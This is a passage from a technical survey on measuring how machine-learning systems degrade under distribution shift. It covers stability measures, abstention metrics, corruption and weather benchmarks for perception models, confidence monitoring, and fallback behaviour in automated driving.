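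Some researchers check their severity scale by testing whether performance falls steadily along it. *INCONVENIENT* (2026), a benchmark of predictions from unrepresentative samples, applies this test to its own settings. One setting, which changes the strength of a single feature's effect, failed because performance in some regression tasks got worse as the change became milder. This probably happened because altering one feature also changes the influence of others. The test is sensible, but once an evaluator has selected a scale because performance falls along it, the fall itself is no longer a finding, although differences between systems on that scale still are.

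### How often each condition occurs

The plain average treats all six severities as equally common. If severity 5 makes up 1% of use and the other five share the rest equally, A's expected score is 86.8 and B's is 93.8. B has the higher expected score as long as severity 5 makes up less than a sixth of use.

Computer engineers faced the problem of measuring degraded performance decades ago, in machines that keep running after losing parts. Reliability was the probability that a machine worked, and performance was how well it did its job while working, but neither measure alone fully described a machine running at half speed. Meyer (1980), in *On Evaluating the Performability of Degradable Computing Systems*, proposed a single measure for both. An engineer lists the levels of service that matter to users and works out the probability of each. A "capability function" links the machine's low-level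 behaviour to these levels. Meyer, Furchtgott and Wu (1980), in *Performability Evaluation of the SIFT Computer*, applied the method to a computer on an air transport mission.

The same idea works for a degradation curve, with severities in place of broken parts. In the example above, B scores at least 93 with probability 99% and 33 with probability 1%. This description shows the collapse, which the expected score of 93.8 hides. The probabilities are hard to estimate, however. Engineers can estimate how often a processor fails from data on many identical processors, but they may have no data on how often a new kind of shift occurs.

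### Percentages that favour weak systems

Ratios such as the retained fraction can make a poor system look robust. A system whose accuracy falls from 50% to 45% retains 0.90 of it, while one that falls from 95% to 80% retains only 0.84, even though it still gets 35 more cases right in every hundred. If the task has two equally common answers, the first system started at chance level, so it had no above-chance accuracy to lose.

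Percentage increases in error exaggerate the effect when a system starts with few errors. The weak system's errors rise by 10%, from 50 to 55 in every hundred, while the strong system's errors rise by 300%, from 5 to 20. Large percentage increases in missed objects, like the one for Faster R-CNN, therefore need to be read alongside the starting number.

Bayram and Ahmed (2023), in *A Domain-Region Based Evaluation of ML Performance Robustness to Covariate Shift*, trained five common types of classifier on artificial data and then moved, stretched or rotated the cloud of data points. Harder classification problems generally led to larger percentage losses in performance. But logistic regression and naive Bayes, two simple methods, had low losses, which Bayram and Ahmed attribute to the two methods' poor performance on the original data.

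*ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that predict the paths of road users, shows how far the two kinds of ranking can differ. The researchers split about 45,000 recorded driving scenarios in three ways, each time holding back 15% for testing. The held-back scenarios were those with the most irrelevant road users, the highest safety relevance, or unusual road layouts. The researchers compared four models with a naive predictor that uses only a vehicle's own past path, not a map or other traffic.

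Each model received two scores. Quality compares its errors with the naive predictor's, and stability compares them with its own errors when the researchers split the data at random. Higher is better for both. These are the averages over the three shifts:

| Predictor | Quality | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 |
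| Naive | 1.00 | 1.03 |

The naive predictor is the most stable model and by far the least accurate. On the safety-relevant scenarios, its error in a vehicle's final position rose by only 3%, from 10.96 to 11.29 metres, while Wayformer's rose by 11%, from 2.11 to 2.36 metres. Wayformer would still be the better choice for a car because its error is much smaller. AutoBot has the lowest stability, but its predicted paths came too close to other road users less often than any other model's.

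The quality score depends on which baseline the evaluator picks, and Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that choosing one is difficult. The stability score can be high simply because the unfamiliar conditions are easier. For example, the unusual road layouts were mostly long straight roads, where the naive predictor's final-position error fell by 5%. A ratio is most useful for comparing systems that have similar scores before the shift. Otherwise, an evaluator should also report the scores before and after the shift.

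### The smallest shift that does too much harm

To produce a degradation curve, an evaluator chooses the shifts and measures the loss under each. *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift* (Namkoong, Ma and Glynn, 2022) instead starts from a tolerated level of loss and estimates the smallest shift that would push a system's average loss past it.

Let $P$ be the distribution of the original data, $R$ the system's loss on a case, and $y$ the tolerated average loss. The stability of the system is

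$$I_y(P)=\inf_{Q}\left\{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P) : \mathbb{E}_Q[R]\ge y\right\}$$

$Q$ is any alternative distribution under which the average loss reaches $y$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far $Q$ is from $P$. It is zero when the two are identical and grows as $Q$ gives more weight to cases that are rare under $P$. A larger $I_y$ means that a larger shift from $P$ is needed for the average loss to reach $y$.

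Searching through every possible $Q$ would be impractical, but a classical result reduces the problem to a search for one number, $\lambda$:

$$I_y(P)=\sup_{\lambda}\left\{\lambda y-\log \mathbb{E}_P\left[e^{\lambda R}\right]\right\}$$

The smallest harmful shift reweights each original case in proportion to $e^{\lambda R}$, which makes high-loss cases more common. Suppose, for example, that the operator tolerates an average loss of 2 and that losses follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, so larger losses are rarer.

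1. For this distribution, $\mathbb{E}_P[e^{\lambda R}] = 1/(1-\lambda)$ when $\lambda$ is below 1.
2. The expression to maximise is therefore $2\lambda + \ln(1-\lambda)$.
3. Its slope, $2 - 1/(1-\lambda)$, is zero at $\lambda = 1/2$.
4. Its value there is $1 - \ln 2$, or $2 - 1 - \ln 2 \approx 0.31$.

Even if conditions do not change, $m$ independent losses may average $y$ or more by luck, but the chance of this is at most $e^{-mI_y}$. For 20 losses in this example, the bound is about 0.2%.

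The main argument for the measure is that people can more easily say how much loss they would tolerate than how large a shift to expect, which standard worst-case methods require as an input. The measure also avoids the problem in the traffic study, where large shifts were often harmless, because it considers only shifts that do harm. But the worst shift of a given size may never happen in practice, so the measure can be too pessimistic.

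The stability measure also needs care when each answer is either right or wrong, because the loss then has only two values and any two classifiers with the same error rate have the same stability. In their main prediction example, Namkoong and colleagues instead use a person's expected error given a short list of characteristics, such as employment and health status. They trained three models on 2015 US survey data to predict whether a low-income person had seen a doctor in the previous two weeks. They set the tolerated error rate at 44%, about three times the error on test data.

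| Model | Test error, 2015 | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (boosted decision trees) | 14.9% | 0.64 |
| Random forest | 15.3% | 0.71 |
| Logistic regression | 15.0% | 0.97 |

On data from later years, up to 2018, LightGBM's accuracy fell substantially, while logistic regression and the random forest held steady. LightGBM had relied too much on the number of home visits by health professionals, whose distribution changed. The stability measure had identified LightGBM as the fragile model from the 2015 data alone. However, it also rated logistic regression well above the random forest, although the two did about equally well on the later data.

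Stability is hard to estimate for large tolerances. An analyst replaces the average of $e^{\lambda R}$ with an average over recorded losses. As the tolerance rises, $\lambda$ rises too, and the few largest losses dominate the average. Among 100 losses from the exponential example, the largest is typically about 5. For a tolerance of 6, the true stability is $6 - 1 - \ln 6$, or about 3.2, but the estimate is usually infinite because no reweighting of losses below 6 can bring their average up to 6.

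Namkoong and colleagues prove that a better estimator would not solve this. For a class of losses with tails similar to those of an exponential distribution, the best possible estimation error from $n$ cases shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/2}$ when the tolerance is moderate. For large tolerances, the exponent gets closer to zero. When it reaches $-1/4$, halving the error takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times at $-1/2$.

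The measure also cannot cover situations that are absent from the original data. If $Q$ gives any probability to something impossible under $P$, the KL divergence is infinite. Reweighting photographs of dry and rainy streets can make rain ten times as common but cannot add snow, so a system with a high stability score could still fail completely in snow. Namkoong and colleagues respond that this matters little in practice because they analyse the loss itself, which it is often natural to assume has a long, continuous range. That assumption can make the answer finite, but it does not establish how large the loss in snow would be.

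*Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (Blanchet, Cui and colleagues, 2024) extends the measure so that a shift can alter cases, for example by blurring or corrupting inputs, as well as reweight them. The extended measure adds a penalty for altering inputs to a penalty for reweighting them. Namkoong and colleagues' version is the special case in which the penalty for alterations is infinite. If both penalties are finite, the evaluator has to decide how much blur is equivalent to a given amount of extra rain.

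### Abstention

The measures so far assume that a system answers every case, but it can also decline to answer. Dymond divides methods for graceful degradation into passive approaches, in which the model handles unfamiliar data without further input, and active approaches, in which it learns from new data. With a passive approach, the model can signal uncertainty, give a coarser answer, or try to recognise a category from a description without having seen examples.

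A model that abstains when it is uncertain needs two measures. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) uses coverage, the fraction of cases that the model answers, and selective risk, which is usually the error rate on answered cases. If a model gives $C$ correct and $E$ wrong answers on $N$ cases,

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{C+E}{N},\qquad \text{selective risk}=\frac{E}{C+E}$$

Developers can reduce the selective risk by making the model abstain more. Here are two invented models on 1,000 questions:

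| Model | Answered | Wrong | Coverage | Error rate on answered cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 900 | 90 | 90% | 10% |
| Cautious | 100 | 2 | 10% | 2% |

The cautious model has a fifth of the other model's error rate but leaves 900 questions for someone else to answer. A model that always abstains makes no errors, and its selective risk is undefined because calculating it would mean dividing by zero. Counting errors over all 1,000 questions does not solve the problem, since the cautious model still has the lower error rate, at 0.2% compared with 9%.

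One remedy is to put a price on errors. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives a correct answer $1-\tau$ points, deducts $\tau$ for a wrong one and gives nothing for abstaining. The average score is

$$U_\tau=\text{coverage}\times(1-\text{selective risk}-\tau)$$

At $\tau = 0.5$, the bold model scores 0.36 and the cautious one 0.048. At $\tau = 0.95$, the penalty for an error is 19 times the reward for a correct answer. The cautious model then scores 0.003 and the bold one −0.045, which would make the bold model worse than one that never answers.

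Many familiar metrics set a penalty for abstaining without stating it. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) points out that overall accuracy treats an abstention as a wrong answer, while a hallucination rate treats it as a correct one. The paper recommends comparing models at the same coverage.

A low error rate also does not show that a model abstains on the right cases. Suppose that at severity 5, System B abstained on 60 of 100 cases. If all 60 were among the 67 it would get wrong, it would answer 40 cases and get 33 right, for an error rate of 17.5%. If it chose the 60 at random, its error rate would stay at about 67%. *I-CALM* (2026) tests for this by requiring a best guess after each abstention. It then subtracts the abstention rate on cases the model gets right from the rate on cases it gets wrong. In this example, the difference is 0.90 for the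 well-chosen abstentions and about zero for the random ones.

With well-chosen abstentions, B still collapses at severity 5, but the collapse appears as a fall in coverage to 40%, which operators can see without knowing the correct answers. They need a fallback for the 60 cases where B abstains.

Telling a model how cautious to be may not work. The 2026 study *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* tested open language models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on short factual questions under a stated scoring rule. Adding one line to the instructions made the models abstain more often, but their abstentions did not follow the stated threshold.

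Researchers commonly compare methods across all thresholds by averaging the selective risk over every level of coverage. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object that this gives too much weight to errors made with high confidence. Suppose a model makes one error in 100 cases. If the error is its most confident answer, the selective risk is 100% when the model answers one case, 50% when it answers two, and so on, for an average of 5.2%. If the error ranks 50th in confidence, the average is 0.7%. Traub and colleagues divide errors by all cases instead of answered cases, which lowers the averages to 1% and 0.5%. Their measure changed the ranking of methods on five of six datasets.

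### Coarser answers

A model can also give a less detailed answer instead of abstaining. *Hierarchical Selective Classification* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2024) gives the example of a model that assigns 33% confidence to each of three malignant tumour types in a brain scan. If the model needed more than 33% confidence to answer, it would normally abstain. But it could still report a malignant tumour with 99% confidence, which is enough for doctors to act on.

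The method arranges the categories in a tree, with specific types at the tips and a single category at the root that contains them all. The model starts from its most likely specific answer and moves towards the root until its confidence in a category passes a threshold. Its confidence in a broad category is the sum of its confidences in the specific types within it.

Accuracy alone is easy to game here too, since "something" is always a correct answer. Goren and colleagues therefore measure how specific an answer is. If a category $v$ contains $|L(v)|$ of the $|L|$ specific types, its coverage is

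$$\phi(v)=1-\frac{\log|L(v)|}{\log|L|}$$

If there are 16 types, an answer that names the exact type has coverage 1, one that names a group of four types has coverage 0.5, and the root, which includes all 16, has coverage 0. For one image classifier, a confidence threshold of 0.77 reduced the error rate from 13% to 4% and the average coverage from 1 to 0.8.

This formula counts types without accounting for what people need to know. In an emergency, "malignant" may be almost as useful to a doctor as the exact tumour type, but the coverage of that answer falls as the number of malignant types in the tree rises. The method also depends on good calibration, which distribution shift tends to destroy.

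### Updating the model and time to recover

Active approaches can also be measured by how long performance takes to recover. In Dymond's example, a city monitors traffic flow, which changes around public holidays, and engineers can retrain the model on holiday data. Dymond distinguishes between small updates based on an operator's labels, retraining for an entirely new kind of data, and methods that prepare a model to learn new tasks quickly. In each case, performance may fall at first and then rise again.

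To measure this, an evaluator plots performance against time. *RESMETRIC* (2025), a software package for such analyses, marks when a dip begins, when performance falls below a chosen threshold, when it rises above the threshold again, and when it settles. *Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment* (2026) also uses a ratio of areas. With $P(t)$ as actual performance and $P_R(t)$ as performance without the disruption, the ratio from the start of the dip at $t_f$ to a later time $t_h$ is

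$$R=\frac{\int_{t_f}^{t_h}P(t)\,dt}{\int_{t_f}^{t_h}P_R(t)\,dt}$$

Like the average of a degradation curve, this ratio can be the same for systems that degrade differently. Suppose two systems normally score 95%. One loses 60 points for one minute and the other loses 6 points for ten minutes. Over 20 minutes, both have a ratio of 0.968. If the lowest acceptable score is 80%, only the first system falls below it, for one minute. The ratio also depends on the length of the window. Over two hours, it would rise to 0.995 for both systems. *Resilient-By-Design* (2024), on wireless networks, describes the same problem of different recoveries with equal areas, and adds the rate of recovery at each moment.

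Performance can also recover because conditions improve, without any change in the system. To account for this, Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, compare two runs of AI agents that relieve overloaded lines in a simulated power grid. In one run, they corrupt the measurements that the agent receives but leave the grid itself unaltered. In the other, the agent receives correct measurements. They measure the area between the two performance curves and how long the agent takes to degrade and to recover. If demand falls at night, the task becomes easier in both runs, so the improvement is not attributed to the agent.

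Retraining also makes the old degradation curve out of date. A traffic model retrained to handle holidays may perform worse on ordinary days, so the evaluator has to repeat the whole test, starting with the reference condition.

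## Perception systems outside their training data

Evaluators can test systems that interpret images by damaging pictures whose correct labels they already know. They set the severity of the damage in software, so the measure of severity doesn't depend on the system's errors.

### Corruption benchmarks

The best-known test of this kind is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019. It measures image classifiers as follows:

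1. Take the test photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures in 1,000 categories.
2. Apply one corruption, such as artificial fog, to every photograph at five levels of severity.
3. Run a classifier that learned from undamaged photographs, and record its error rate at each level.
4. Add up the five error rates and divide by the total for a reference model, the 2012 network AlexNet, on the same pictures.
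5. Repeat this for 15 corruptions and average the results.

The corruptions imitate four sources of damage: noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as compression. There are also four extra corruptions, which *BIRD* (2025) uses to check whether robustness to the main 15 carries over to others. With $E_{s,c}$ as the classifier's error rate under corruption $c$ at severity $s$, its corruption error is

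$$\mathrm{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

Dividing by AlexNet's errors stops the hardest corruptions from dominating the average. Suppose a classifier gets 20%, 25%, 30%, 40% and 55% of pictures wrong at five increasing levels of fog, and AlexNet gets 60%, 65%, 72%, 80% and 88% wrong (all invented figures). The totals are 170 and 365, so the corruption error is 47%. But the classifier may just be better at recognising objects in any weather, so Hendrycks and Dietterich also defined a relative version, which first subtracts each model's error on undamaged pictures from its error at each level. If the errors on undamaged pictures are 15% for the classifier and 44% for AlexNet, the totals fall to 95 and 145, and the relative figure is 66%.

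A model can fail on a damaged picture because the damage is unfamiliar or because the picture no longer contains the answer, and more training can help only with the first problem. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out level 5, the highest severity, because the damage often hides the object. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader et al., 2025) uses only level 3, on the grounds that level 1 is too weak and level 5 too strong.

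### Successors to ImageNet-C

Noise and blur were unfamiliar to classifiers trained only on ImageNet's clean photographs. Many newer models are trained on huge collections of web images, which include plenty of blurred and over-compressed pictures. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched one such collection, LAION, and easily found pictures that resemble ImageNet-C's. A model may therefore score well on ImageNet-C because it was trained on similar images.

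Their replacement uses six distortions that are rare even on the web. One rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of smaller pictures, another covers it with stickers, and a third breaks it into bent vertical lines. They applied each distortion at five intensities to 273 photographs in each of 16 broad categories, producing more than 130,000 images.

One large model got 99.8% of the undistorted pictures right. Its accuracy on distorted ones ranged from 25% for stickers to 88% for a checkerboard of light and dark squares, and averaged 57%. After extra training on distorted pictures, the average rose to 88%, so most of its errors had come from unfamiliarity with the distortions. Li and colleagues also tested 19 people in a laboratory. The best models performed about as well as the best person on three distortions and much better on the other three.

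The distortion intensities were chosen to make accuracy decline gradually, down to chance level for either people or a standard model, so the decline is not a finding. The paper also cites low accuracy as evidence that the distortions are unfamiliar. This is circular, although a separate comparison of image features supports the same conclusion.

### Bad weather on the road

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five object detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from the driving dataset BDD100K. They then tested the detectors, without adjustment, on real images of fog, rain, snow and night from another dataset, ACDC. The score, mean average precision (mAP), is averaged here over cars, buses, trucks and people. It runs from 0 to 1, and missed objects and false alarms both lower it.

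| Detector | Score in clear daylight | Loss in fog | Loss in rain | Loss in snow | Loss at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11m | 0.68 | 0% | 24% | 24% | 54% |
| YOLOv8m | 0.67 | 0.2% | 25% | 23% | 53% |
| YOLOv8n | 0.60 | 0% | 29% | 24% | 58% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.56 | 0% | 19% | 16% | 50% |
| DETR | 0.28 | 3% | 35% | 24% | 63% |

In fog, every detector's pedestrian score fell by 9% to 13%. Higher bus scores offset this loss in the table's overall fog figures, but the foggy images contain only 23 buses. The overall night figures are also unreliable, because a quarter of their weight comes from only 22 trucks. Pedestrian scores at night, which are based on 829 people, fell by 35% to 49%. All these losses also include the effect of any differences between the two datasets' cameras and streets.

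Faster R-CNN kept the largest share of its clear-weather score, 80% on average. YOLO11m kept 75% but scored higher than Faster R-CNN in all four conditions, so this is another case where the weaker system has the better ratio.

ACDC does not grade its fog by density, so these results cannot form a curve. Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, built a simulated dataset that can. It shows the same driving scenes in clear air and at three fog densities. If $J$ is the clear colour of a point at distance $d$ and $A$ is the colour of the fog, the camera records

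$$I=J\,e^{-\beta d}+A\,(1-e^{-\beta d})$$

A larger $\beta$ means denser fog. Visibility, the distance at which contrast falls to 5% of its clear-air value, is $\ln(20)/\beta$, or about $3/\beta$.

| Visibility | $\beta$ (per metre) | Score after training on clear scenes | Vehicles found | Score after training on the same fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0 | 0.692 | 62% | – |
| 165 m | 0.018 | 0.561 | 56% | 0.693 |
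| 100 m | 0.030 | 0.459 | 44% | 0.716 |
| 50 m | 0.060 | 0.272 | 25% | 0.647 |

Training the detector on dense fog recovered about nine-tenths of the lost performance, so most of the problem was again unfamiliarity with the conditions. Using software to remove the fog from images before detection recovered at most half. The program that restored the clear image most faithfully was not the one that helped the detector most, so how closely an image resembles a clear one is a poor guide to how well a detector will do.

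The clear-trained detector degrades fairly steadily, losing between 0.06 and 0.09 for each 0.01 increase in $\beta$. In *MSC-Bench* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, detectors that combine cameras with laser sensors held steady in simulated fog at 300 and 150 metres and dropped sharply at 50. This may be an abrupt failure, but the fog levels are also unevenly spaced. By the formula above, $\beta$ rises by 0.01 between the first two levels and by 0.04 between the last two.

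### Losing a sensor

Many self-driving systems combine cameras with LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses. In *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) tested whether either sensor could serve as a fallback by cutting off one at a time. One version of the detector BEVFusion scored 66.9 mAP (out of 100) with both sensors and 56.2 without cameras. Without LiDAR it scored 0.0, even though a detector that uses only cameras scored 32.6 on the same data. BEVFusion failed because it had learned to rely on LiDAR, and the empty LiDAR data disrupted the representation that both sensors share.

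Zhang and colleagues then added a separate path for camera data and trained it first. When they trained the combined system, they removed LiDAR from a quarter of the examples and cameras from another quarter. The new system scored 32.8 without LiDAR and 68.3 with both sensors. When they trained it without removing LiDAR from any examples, the score without LiDAR fell to 5.2. The fallback therefore worked because the designers had anticipated this failure and included it in training.

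The new system improved less on the original BEVFusion in simulated snow, which disturbs both sensors. Across five severities, the original scored 59.4, 48.8, 28.1, 7.0 and 0.5, and the new system scored 61.0, 51.6, 31.8, 12.1 and 2.5.

### A pathology model at two new hospitals

After deployment, operators often have no correct answers with which to measure accuracy. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (Guan and Zhou, 2026) examines what operators can monitor instead. Its model, PathGen-CLIP, computes the probability that a microscope image of tissue shows a tumour by comparing the image with two short descriptions, one of a tumour and one of normal tissue.

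The test images came from five hospitals, and the model had not trained on any of them. Three hospitals use the same scanner, and the researchers pooled their 33,560 images as the reference. The other two use different scanners and supplied 34,904 and 85,054 images. Half the images in each group show tumours. From each outside hospital, the researchers drew 20 batches of 5,000 images and took three kinds of measurement:

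- **Input shift:** four statistical measures of how far a batch lies from the reference images, each divided by its usual value for batches from the reference hospitals.
- **Confidence:** twice the average distance of the tumour probability $p$ from 50%, or $\frac{2}{n}\sum_i|p_i-0.5|$. A probability of 47% counts as 0.06 and one of 80% as 0.6.
- **Performance:** the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a random tumour image a higher tumour probability than a random normal image. Guessing gives 0.5.

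| Measurement | Hospital 4 | Hospital 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein distance and maximum mean discrepancy | About 25 times the usual value | About 25 times the usual value |
| Mahalanobis distance | About 130 times | About 270 times |
| Change in confidence | −0.05 to −0.06 | +0.09 to +0.12 |
| Change in AUC | −0.23 to −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.06 |

The fourth input measure, a classifier for telling outside images from reference images, also separated them easily at both hospitals. Input monitoring would therefore have raised an alarm at both, although performance fell substantially only at hospital 4. Measured by Mahalanobis distance, the shift was larger at hospital 5, where the model did slightly better. Confidence monitoring would have raised an alarm only at hospital 4, where the probabilities for tumour and normal images moved towards 50% and overlapped. At hospital 5 they stayed well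 apart. A second confidence measure, based on entropy, gave the same result.

Guan and Zhou recommend input monitoring as an early warning that something has changed, and confidence monitoring to judge whether the change is harmful. The evidence for using confidence this way is thin, because the 20 batches from each hospital are samples of the same images, so the study compares only one harmful shift with one harmless one. Tumours would also be rarer in routine use than in the study, where they appear in half the images, and a change in the proportion of tumour images could move average confidence even if the model worked as well as before. Above all, the method works only if the model becomes less confident when it starts to fail.

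### Confident error

Many models become overconfident when their inputs degrade. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 16 image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers from which a small classifier picks a category. They used four sets of satellite and aerial images and added artificial cloud at five levels, covering from about a fifth of the image to all of it. Average accuracy fell from 84% on clear images to 34% at level 3 and 15% at level 5. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 4 percentage points on clear images. At level 5 the gap ranged from 32 to 82 points, and confidence was almost always too high.

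The models' high confidence at level 5 is a more serious fault than their low accuracy. Thick cloud can hide the ground from any system, but a well-calibrated model would have given its predictions low confidence.

The encoders trained on satellite or aerial images became more overconfident than those trained on everyday photographs. Their internal representations changed less when images were corrupted, but lost just as much useful information. About 14% of their answers were wrong, made with over 90% confidence, and based on a strongly altered representation, compared with 6% for the other encoders. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that training for stable features may also keep confidence stable, but their evidence is correlational. Standard corrections such as rescaling the confidence scores and averaging five classifiers did not counteract the overconfidence. A Gaussian-process classifier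 roughly halved the gap between confidence and accuracy under severe cloud, but tripled it on clear images.

A rise in confidence like the one at hospital 5 is therefore ambiguous unless the correct answers are known. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) points out that such a rise may reflect either stronger evidence or overconfident error.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that recent foundation models, large models that developers adapt to many tasks, tend to be underconfident on familiar images. As the images became more corrupted, these models' accuracy fell but their calibration improved, while older models became more overconfident. The improvement may be partly because the foundation models started out underconfident. If a model is 85% accurate but only 70% confident, and corruption lowers these figures to 68% and 62%, the gap shrinks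 from 15 points to 6 even though the model is less accurate.

Another problem with object detectors is that a missed object has no confidence score, so measures of calibration leave it out. In the weather study by Mahin and colleagues, the average gap between YOLOv8n's confidence and its accuracy was only 1.6 points in clear daylight and 1.4 at night, even though the model missed three-quarters of the pedestrians at night.

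### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Many systems include an out-of-distribution detector, which flags inputs unlike the training data. Detecting unfamiliar inputs is a different task from detecting errors. Suppose a traffic-sign reader processes 1,000 images, 800 familiar and 200 unfamiliar, and misreads 40 of the familiar ones and 60 of the unfamiliar ones. A perfect detector would flag only the 200 unfamiliar images. It would catch 60 of the 100 errors, miss the 40 on familiar images, and flag 140 images that the reader had read correctly.

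*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) used radar images to compare the accuracy of 50 trained models with the share of test images that a detector judged familiar. The correlation was statistically significant on only one dataset, where it was a modest 0.30 to 0.36. The share of images judged familiar was therefore a poor predictor of which models would be accurate.

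A more accurate model is not necessarily better at recognising unfamiliar inputs. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) examined 56 image classifiers and averaged the results of many detection methods. Detection improved as accuracy on ordinary test images rose to 76%, the level of a standard model, and then declined. In *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (2023), Corso, Karamadian and colleagues analysed over 500 models and found that accuracy, robustness to shift, calibration and detection of unfamiliar inputs were largely independent, so an evaluator has to measure each one separately.

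### Artificial damage and natural change

Artificial corruptions are easy to produce and grade, but they are useful only if they predict how a system performs in real conditions. Agnihotri and colleagues tested this by correlating models' scores on artificial corruptions with their scores on ACDC's images of real weather. The models label every pixel of a street scene, and all had trained on the same clear-weather dataset.

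| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

They conclude that artificial corruptions are a reliable proxy overall, though not for every condition. Even the overall result needs some caution, because the correlation is between models' scores, not between how much performance they lose. A generally strong model will tend to do well on both tests even if the two kinds of damage have little in common. That makes the weak result for fog more striking. The result for night is less surprising, since ImageNet-C's brightness corruption makes pictures lighter.

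A correlation also does not measure the size of the loss. YOLOv8m lost 0.2% of its score in ACDC's real fog, while a detector of the same design lost between 19% and 61% in FogDrive's simulated fog. The two studies used different training data and counted different objects, and the density of the real fog is unknown, so the results do not contradict each other, but an engineer could not have predicted either loss from the other.

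Tests with artificially corrupted images can also make failures seem easier to notice than they are. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) tested classifiers on new subtypes of categories they had been trained on, such as dog breeds missing from the training data. For each dataset, it chose a severity of artificial corruption that reduced accuracy as much as the new subtypes did. Average confidence fell by 17.3 points under corruption but by only 9.9 points for the new subtypes. An operator who set a confidence alarm using blurred and noisy images could therefore miss a natural change that reduces accuracy just as much.

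### Accuracy on the line

It would take much less work to measure a model's accuracy in planned conditions and use that to predict its accuracy in others. When researchers plot many models' accuracy on familiar data against their accuracy on shifted data, the points often fall close to a straight line. *Data Curation Matters* (2025) describes how to use this pattern, known as "accuracy on the line". An analyst fits the line to models tested on both kinds of data, then uses it to predict a new model's accuracy on shifted data from its accuracy on familiar data. The line can be steep or shallow, so the predicted accuracy may be low for every model.

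The weather study fits the pattern fairly well. The five detectors rank in almost the same order by their scores in clear daylight as by their average in bad weather. Only Faster R-CNN and YOLOv8n change places.

The satellite study does not fit it so well. Lehmann and colleagues used Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, to compare the rankings of their 16 encoders before and after corruption. For accuracy, τ was 0.39 under moderate cloud, 0.05 under moderate sensor noise and −0.13 under the heaviest noise, so the ranking on clean images was useless for predicting the ranking under noise. The ranking by calibration was even less stable, with a τ of 0.07 under moderate cloud.

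*MSC-Bench* is another exception. Liu and colleagues tested six driving detectors under 16 combinations of weather, misalignment and sensor failure. Is-Fusion scored highest on uncorrupted data, with 74.0 out of 100, and kept 62% of that score on average under corruption. CMT scored 72.9 and kept 67%, so its average score under corruption was higher, at about 49 compared with 46.

Much of the disagreement may come from how widely the models' ordinary accuracy varies in each study. The detectors in the weather study score from 0.28 to 0.68 in clear daylight, and differences that large mostly persist when the weather changes. The six models in *MSC-Bench* all score between 69 and 74 under ordinary conditions, and most of the satellite encoders are also close together on clean images. When models are this close, their ordinary accuracy does little to predict which will perform better in other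 conditions. Buyers usually choose between systems of similar quality, so they have the most to gain from a test in the conditions they expect.

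## Vehicles and learned policies outside planned conditions

A car's driving errors change what its cameras record next, whereas an image classifier's error on one photograph has no effect on the next photograph. If the car drifts towards the kerb, the next image comes from a position that may be rare in the training data, so another error becomes more likely. Suppose a driving program makes a wrong decision 1% of the time in familiar situations. Over 100 decisions, it would average one error if errors didn't affect later decisions. If the first error instead put the car in a situation where every later decision was also wrong, the average would be about 37. A test on recorded images of familiar situations would give 99% accuracy in both cases.

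A moving car keeps moving if its software stops making decisions, so it cannot abstain as a classifier can. Its fallback has to be another manoeuvre, which could itself cause harm. Evaluators therefore need to measure the fallback as well as ordinary driving.

### Noticing, choosing and stopping

A fallback in automated driving ends in a minimal risk condition, a stable and normally stationary state for a vehicle that cannot or should not continue its trip. The system must first detect that it is leaving its operational design domain or can no longer drive properly. It must then choose a response, such as slowing down, pulling over, stopping in its lane or asking a remote worker for help. Each step can fail separately and needs its own measures.

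| Step | Example of a failure | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the boundary | The car enters a closed lane as if it were open | Share of boundaries missed, false alarms per hour, delay before detection |
| Choose a response | The car pulls over when it should stay still | Share of wrong choices, time spent waiting for a remote answer |
| Reach a minimal risk condition | The car stops in the middle of a junction | Share of attempts completed, distance needed to stop, harm during and after the stop |

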